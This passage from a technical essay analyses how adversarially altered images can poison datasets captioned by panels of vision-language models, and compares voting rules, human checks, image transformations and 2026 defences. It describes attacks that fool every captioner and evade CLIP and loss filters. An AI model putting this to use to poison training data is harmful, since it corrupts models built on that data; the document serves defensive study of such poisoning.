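### Different models that fit equally well

Medical statisticians have studied linked errors for decades. In 1985, according to Walter and Irwig's summary, Vacek found that positively correlated errors could make the independent model overestimate or underestimate how common a disease is.

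Adding dependence to the model doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because assuming the wrong kind can also bias the estimates, as Albert and Dodd (2004) showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*. With a small number of tests, comparing likelihoods may not reveal which kind is right. For example, the two explanations of the disputed images above fit about equally well, but one puts A's accuracy on cats at 95% and the other at 84%. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of methods for diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that two common forms of dependence are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten or fewer tests. Few developers would run ten captioners on every image, so this difficulty would usually apply to caption aggregation.

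Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, simulated data with linked errors and fitted models with pair terms of the same form as those in the Ising model. When they specified the correct pairs in advance, the estimates were substantially better than those from a model that assumed independent errors. They also tried including every pair, with priors that pull unnecessary terms towards zero. This worked reasonably well when errors were linked only among people with the disease, but the fitting often failed to converge when the links were more complex.

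In medicine, biology may indicate which tests have linked errors, for instance when two tests detect the same antibodies. A developer could similarly allow for a link between any two captioners that share an image encoder. This is a sensible starting point, but the attack by Nie and colleagues also succeeded against models that train their own encoders.

Another option is to report a range of estimates, since the votes can't determine how strong the dependence is. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) does this for panels of three judges. In one simulated case, the true share of successes was 0.525 and the estimate under independence was 0.502. Allowing for as much dependence as the simulation contained gave a range of 0.413 to 0.597, which includes the true value but is wide. The paper stresses that the limit on dependence has to come from outside the votes.

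### Correlations from clean images

A developer could measure how often captioners err together on clean images and build those rates into the model. Suppose B and C, in the panel of three, each call 1% of clean statues cats. The next table assumes 1,000 cats and 10,000 statues, with no further re-estimation. It shows how B and C's shared errors on clean images affect the posterior for an altered statue that fools them both.

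| Clean statues that both B and C call "cat" | Error correlation | Posterior for "cat" on an altered statue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.5% | 0.49 | 0.16 |

If B and C often make this mistake together on clean images, the model gives their agreement less weight and A's vote wins. But the model will also relabel some real cats on which only A made a mistake. The protection works only if the same two captioners share the same confusion on clean images. An attacker can choose a confusion that never occurs naturally, such as cow and sunflower, or fool two captioners whose ordinary errors are independent. In either case the first row applies, and the clean data give no protection.

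Measuring correlations on the poisoned dataset itself has the opposite problem, because a rare attack barely changes an average. In the example, 125 altered images among 10,000 statues raise the correlation between the errors of B and C on statues from 0 to 0.55. Among a million statues, the same 125 images raise it to only 0.01.

Even without an attack, the average correlation between models' errors is a poor guide to rare joint failures. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured a mean error correlation of 0.464 among 15 leading models. A standard statistical model with that correlation predicted that all 15 would fail together on 0.11% of questions, but they did so on 3.3% (16 of 480). The gap remained with only one model from each provider. A panel can therefore look fairly diverse on average and still have a small set of images on which every captioner fails.

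### An error that every captioner shares

If an alteration fools all four captioners, even the two-against-two splits disappear. In the example, unaltered cats produce about 815 unanimous "cat" votes, and the 125 altered statues bring the total to about 940. The Dawid–Skene model can fit this total with 1,125 cats and a slightly higher recognition rate for the captioners. It predicts 938 unanimous votes, so it fits almost perfectly while mislabelling every altered image.

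Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general version of this result for judges that give numerical scores. Each score is the true quality plus the judge's error, apart from a constant offset. Now add any amount *h* to the true quality of a response and subtract *h* from every judge's error:

(quality + *h*) + (error − *h*) = quality + error.

A poor response that every judge overrates by the same amount can receive the same scores as a good one, so we cannot tell the two apart from the scores alone.

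Disagreement measures only the part of the error that the judges don't share. Suppose three judges have independent errors, each with a variance of 1. The expected disagreement, measured as the average squared distance from the panel's mean score, is 2/3, and the variance of the mean score's error is 1/3. If the judges also share an error with a variance of 4, the mean's error variance rises to 4.33, but the expected disagreement is still 2/3.

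Adding more judges doesn't remove this limit. Afrin and Shihab conclude that identifying a shared error requires outside evidence about quality or additional assumptions about the errors. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for labels: if language models' errors are allowed to depend on one another in any way, the Dawid–Skene approach no longer gives a unique answer, leaving only a range of possible answers.

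Even a range for the number of cats requires information from outside the panel's labels. Suppose the developer knows that captioner A mislabels at most 5% of the 11,000 images. A labels about 1,049 of them as cats, so the true number is between about 499 and 1,599, however the other captioners label the images. That range includes both the true count of 1,000 and the poisoned panel's figure of 1,125.

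## What must be added to catch a coordinated attack?

When an alteration fools every captioner, their votes look just like votes on a real cat, so the developer needs evidence from outside the panel. The voting rule also has to change, because a rule that always picks a winner will sometimes pick the attacker's label. A fuller pipeline might run as follows:

1. Caption every image with a panel whose members use different vision encoders, so that fewer alterations fool all of them.
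2. Store every captioner's vote, with its model version and prompt.
3. Fit the Dawid–Skene model and replace any captioner whose confusion matrix shows a systematic fault.
4. Set aside the images on which captioners name conflicting concepts.
5. Ask people to check some of those images and a sample of the images that the panel agreed on.
6. Look for signs of alteration in the images themselves.

Storing the votes takes little space, since five one-byte labels for each of 100 million images fill half a gigabyte. A developer who keeps only the winning labels can't refit the model later, add a captioner, or find the images whose labels depended on a compromised captioner's vote.

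### Choosing the panel

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports that image alterations do their damage mainly in the vision encoder. If every captioner uses a version of CLIP, the attacker has only one kind of encoder to fool. Using different encoders helps, as CogVLM's did, but it helps less against newer attacks.

A developer can add a captioner whose encoder has been hardened by training on altered images with their true captions. Malik and colleagues built such a version of LLaVA and scored its captions with CIDEr, which measures similarity to captions written by people. Under a strong attack, the ordinary version scored 1.1 and the hardened one 41.6. Hardening lowered the score on unaltered images only slightly, from 100.3 to 96.1. In a small test of attacks that aimed for a particular false caption, as a poisoner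 would, the ordinary version failed almost every time, while the hardened one largely resisted. These attacks could change each pixel by at most half as much as Wu and colleagues allowed, so a hardened captioner might do worse against theirs.

The hardened encoder needs its own captioner. When Malik and colleagues combined a hardened encoder with an ordinary CLIP encoder in the same model, the CIDEr score under a moderate attack fell from 93.2 to 18.1, presumably because the attacker only had to mislead the ordinary encoder.

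### Relabel or discard?

A captioner that resists the attack helps little if the others can outvote it. A unanimity rule prevents this by keeping an image only if all captioners give it the same label. The share of altered images that get through is then at most the attack's success rate against the most resistant captioner. The figures below are calculated from the published success rates.

| Panel and attack | False majority, if independent | All three fooled, if independent | All three fooled, at most |
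|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, BLIP-3, CogVLM (Wu and colleagues) | 66% | 11% | 19% |
| Seed 2.0, MiMo V2.5, MiniMax M3 (Nie and colleagues) | 63% | 20% | 49% |
| GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 (Nie and colleagues) | 90% | 51% | 77% |

Unanimity helps a lot in the first two cases, but in the third it may still let half of the altered images through.

The unanimity rule also discards good data. If three captioners are each right 95% of the time and err independently, they all give the right label on 0.95³ = 86% of clean images, so the developer loses about 14%. With five captioners the loss is 23%. Real captioners share mistakes, which reduces the loss. At a correlation of 0.53, Bugaud's average between model families, the loss with three captioners would be between 7% and 9%.

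A milder rule discards an image only if two captioners name different listed concepts, such as "cat" and "statue". Votes for "other" don't count as a conflict. The next table applies the rules to the earlier example of 1,000 cats and 10,000 statues, 125 of them altered. As before, captioners that aren't fooled by an alteration label the altered images correctly.

| Rule | Clean images lost | False labels if two are fooled | False labels if all three are fooled |
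|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel by majority vote | 25 | 125 | 125 |
| Discard if labels conflict | 322 | 0 | 125 |
| Discard unless unanimous | 1,550 | 0 | 125 |

If the alterations fool all three captioners, no labels conflict, and every rule in the table keeps all 125 false labels. If they fool only two, discarding images with conflicting labels removes every false label and about 3% of the clean images.

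Discarding images is the wrong response to a compromised captioner. If captioner C writes "cat" for 30% of statues, both discard rules remove at least 30% of the statues, while Dawid–Skene labels nearly all of them correctly. The pipeline therefore checks for faulty captioners before it sets images aside. If the attacker alters images instead, discarding does limited damage, because the attacker can trigger the removal only of images they supplied.

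Captioners also disagree more about unusual images, such as a statue of a cat, and discarding these would give the generator a narrower range of examples. Wu and colleagues raise the same objection to filters based on training loss. People can relabel some of the images instead of discarding them, since any altered pixels seem harmless under a correct caption.

### Adding labels from people

Human checkers make a good anchor because the alterations to the images are too small for them to notice. They still make mistakes, but the attack doesn't cause those mistakes. They should see each image before any caption, since a false caption might influence them, and they shouldn't ask a VLM for help, because the alteration could make its answer wrong.

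Human labels can enter the EM fit in two ways. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* used them to set the starting frequencies and matrices, but EM can move away from a starting point. The other way is to clamp the known labels by resetting the posterior of each checked image to 1 for the human label after every E-step, so that the M-step always counts the image correctly.

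Braylan and colleagues cite studies in which even a few known labels improved accuracy on simple tasks. The benefit is greatest when each item has few annotators, as with a panel of three.

However, clamping doesn't make the model account for shared errors. Suppose people label half of the 125 altered statues and the program clamps those labels. The calculated posterior for "cat" on the other half is still about 0.96, because EM still treats the errors of B and C as independent.

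The developer can learn more from the same labels by grouping the checked images by vote pattern. If most of the checked images that A called "statue" and the others called "cat" turn out to be statues, the developer should relabel or discard every image with that pattern, whatever posterior the model gives it. The counts also show how often B and C err together, which a model with pair terms can't estimate from the votes of three captioners alone.

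The developer should choose the images to check after the captioners have finished. *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison* (2016) warns that a malicious labeller can do well at first and turn hostile later, and proposes collecting expert labels once labelling is complete. A compromised captioner could likewise pass a standard test and fail only on the training images.

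### How many images to check

If a share *f* of the labels is false, *n* random checks miss all of them with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the developer needs

*n* ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − *f*).

When 0.1% of labels are false, this takes about 3,000 checks. Checking where false labels are concentrated reduces the number sharply. The table compares the original example with a dataset that has a hundred times as many cats and statues but still only 125 altered images.

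| Images to sample from | Checks needed, 11,000 images | Checks needed, 1.1 million images |
|---|---|---|
| The whole dataset | 263 | about 26,400 |
| Images labelled "cat" | 26 | about 2,400 |
| Images with two votes for "cat" and one for "statue" | 2 | 74 |

The second row assumes that the 125 false labels are mixed in with those of the real cats, so in the smaller dataset 125 of these 1,125 labels are false. The last row applies only when the alterations fool exactly two captioners. If they fool all three, the false labels are among the unanimous ones, and the developer has to sample from everything labelled "cat".

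A developer who doesn't know which concept is under attack could check 26 images for each of 100 labels, which would take about seven hours at ten seconds per image. But 26 checks reliably find an attack only if it affects at least about 11% of a label's images. In the fine-tuning experiment by Wu and colleagues, 25 false captions per concept did serious harm. If each concept had 500 images, 5% of them would have false captions, and reliably finding at least one would take 59 checks per label.

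### Transforming and filtering the images

An alteration depends on fine detail, so a slight change to the image can disrupt the alteration. The developer therefore shows the captioner a transformed copy of each image and trains the generator on the original. Wu and colleagues tried three transformations, and the table gives the share of altered images that still received a false caption after each one.

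| Transformation | Basic attack | Attack prepared for compression | Attack designed to transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% | 77% |
| Blur | 11% | 42% | 83% |
| Random noise | 26% | 63% | 70% |

Although the attack was prepared only for compression, it also did much better against blur and noise. Generators trained on the resulting captions failed on the target concepts 76% to 94% of the time.

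The team also tested filters, each set to discard 5% of the clean data. Filtering by image quality removed 6% of the poison, filtering by caption quality removed 1%, and dropping the pairs with the highest training loss removed 45%. The CLIP filter stopped the basic attack but not the prepared one, and it removed only 13% of the images from the transferable attack. An attacker can therefore fool CLIP, just as they can fool the models on the panel.

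Diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and then uses a generative model to remove it, cut the prepared attack's success rate to 1.7%. That attack was not designed to withstand purification, so one that was might succeed more often. Purification also removed detail needed for captioning. The average CLIP similarity between captions and images fell from 0.31 to 0.24, and more than a quarter of the dataset dropped below the usual cut-off of 0.2.

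Purifying 50,000 images took over 26 days on one GPU, or about 45 seconds per image. At that rate, 100 million images would take about 1.25 million GPU-hours, nine times as many as MONET's captions took, though the purification ran on an older GPU. Purifying only the 447 images that the conflict rule sets aside in the example would take less than six hours.

### Defences from 2026

Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026), in *SmoothShift*, partly explain why transformations work. A vision encoder divides an image into square patches, 14 pixels wide in LLaVA-1.5, and an alteration's effect depends on where each pixel lies within its patch. In one example, shifting the image by three pixels restored the right answer, but shifting it by 14 pixels, which moves whole patches, did not.

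Their defence smooths the image slightly and then shifts, rotates or resizes it, using random settings. With pixel changes as large as Wu and colleagues allowed, LLaVA's CIDEr score was 83.5 with the defence and 2.7 without it. On clean images, it was 114.3 with the defence and 115.1 without it. These attacks tried to spoil the caption, which is easier than planting a chosen one, but they didn't take the defence into account. When Chen and colleagues tested an attacker who did, on questions about text in images, the defence still helped, but less.

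Random transformation settings suit this problem well because a poisoner must publish the image before the developer chooses them. Chen and colleagues found that an alteration tuned to one shift generally works less well under another. A developer could also show each captioner a differently transformed copy, which might make the captioners' errors less correlated, but this is untested.

*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) uses the same fragility to detect altered images. It makes ten harmless variants of each image, such as crops and compressed copies, and flags the image if the encoder's output changes too much. It then captions all the variants of a flagged image, and if those captions also diverge, a language model combines the details they agree on. Across three captioners and three existing attacks, it caught between 91% and 99.9% of altered images and wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of clean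 ones. If one image in 1,000 were altered, about 98% of the flagged images would be clean, so a flag is better used to select images for checking than as proof of an attack.

The variants need to be of several kinds. One attack already accounted for cropping, and a crops-only version of the defence did no better against it than no defence.

*PDA* varies the questions instead of the image. It raised a model's accuracy at recognising objects under attack from 25% to 57%, and attackers who allowed for its rewording only reduced this to 53–55%. It improved captions much less, raising their quality score from 0.753 to 0.774, compared with 0.858 for captions of unaltered images. In a separate timing test, the full method took 15.5 seconds per image instead of 4.5.

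Most of these results probably overstate how well the defences work. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes the standard test as one in which the attacker doesn't know about the defence. In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) found that existing defences for CLIP-style models degrade sharply as attacks get stronger, because their settings suit only a narrow range of attack strengths.

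### What the extra captions cost

The table shows the estimated cost of adding one captioner for 100 million images. The commercial prices are those Wu and colleagues reported in 2025 and may have changed since. The other two rows assume a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Captioner | Price or computing time | Cost for 100 million images |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure AI | $0.60 per 1,000 captions | $60,000 |
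| Google Vertex AI | $1.50 per 1,000 captions | $150,000 |
| Average of the four in MONET | about 33,000 GPU-hours | about $66,000 |
| The small captioner in GPIC | about 1,500 GPU-hours | about $3,000 |

Only one captioner has to write a long description. The others can give a short label, which should take less computing time.

In a large dataset, the limit becomes the time people have to review images. If the conflict rule sets aside 3% of 100 million images, checking them all at ten seconds each would take more than 8,000 hours, so the developer would have to discard most of them and check a sample.

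### The missing experiment

A decisive test would compare Dawid–Skene with simpler rules on the same poisoned images:

| Part of the experiment | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Panels | One, three, five and seven captioners, with similar or different encoders, with and without a hardened one |
| Attacks | A compromised captioner; images altered to fool one captioner, to transfer, or to fool the whole panel |
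| Ways of choosing a label | Best single captioner, highest CLIP score, majority vote, Dawid–Skene, a model with pair terms, discarding on conflict |
| Reference points | Labels from people, and discarding the same number of images at random |

The researchers should record the label each captioner gave to every altered image and publish how often each combination of labels occurred. This is the most important measurement and one of the easiest. With 1,000 altered images, they could estimate a joint failure rate of 15% to within about two percentage points.

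At least one tested attacker should know the panel, the fitted weights and the rule for discarding images. This attacker could target the captioners with the most weight, or fool a different pair on each image. The researchers should also vary the number of altered images, since a small attack barely changes the fitted model.

Counting surviving false captions takes far less computing than training generators. Wu and colleagues needed more than ten days on one GPU to train even their smallest generator from scratch. Researchers could therefore do the count for every combination in the table and train generators only for the most informative ones, repeating each run to measure chance variation. Some runs should use a realistic share of poison, such as 0.1% or less, and include the later training on human preferences that weakened the poisoning in Duan and colleagues' experiment. For each generator,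 researchers should report how often it draws the wrong concept and how much discarding data worsens its ordinary images.
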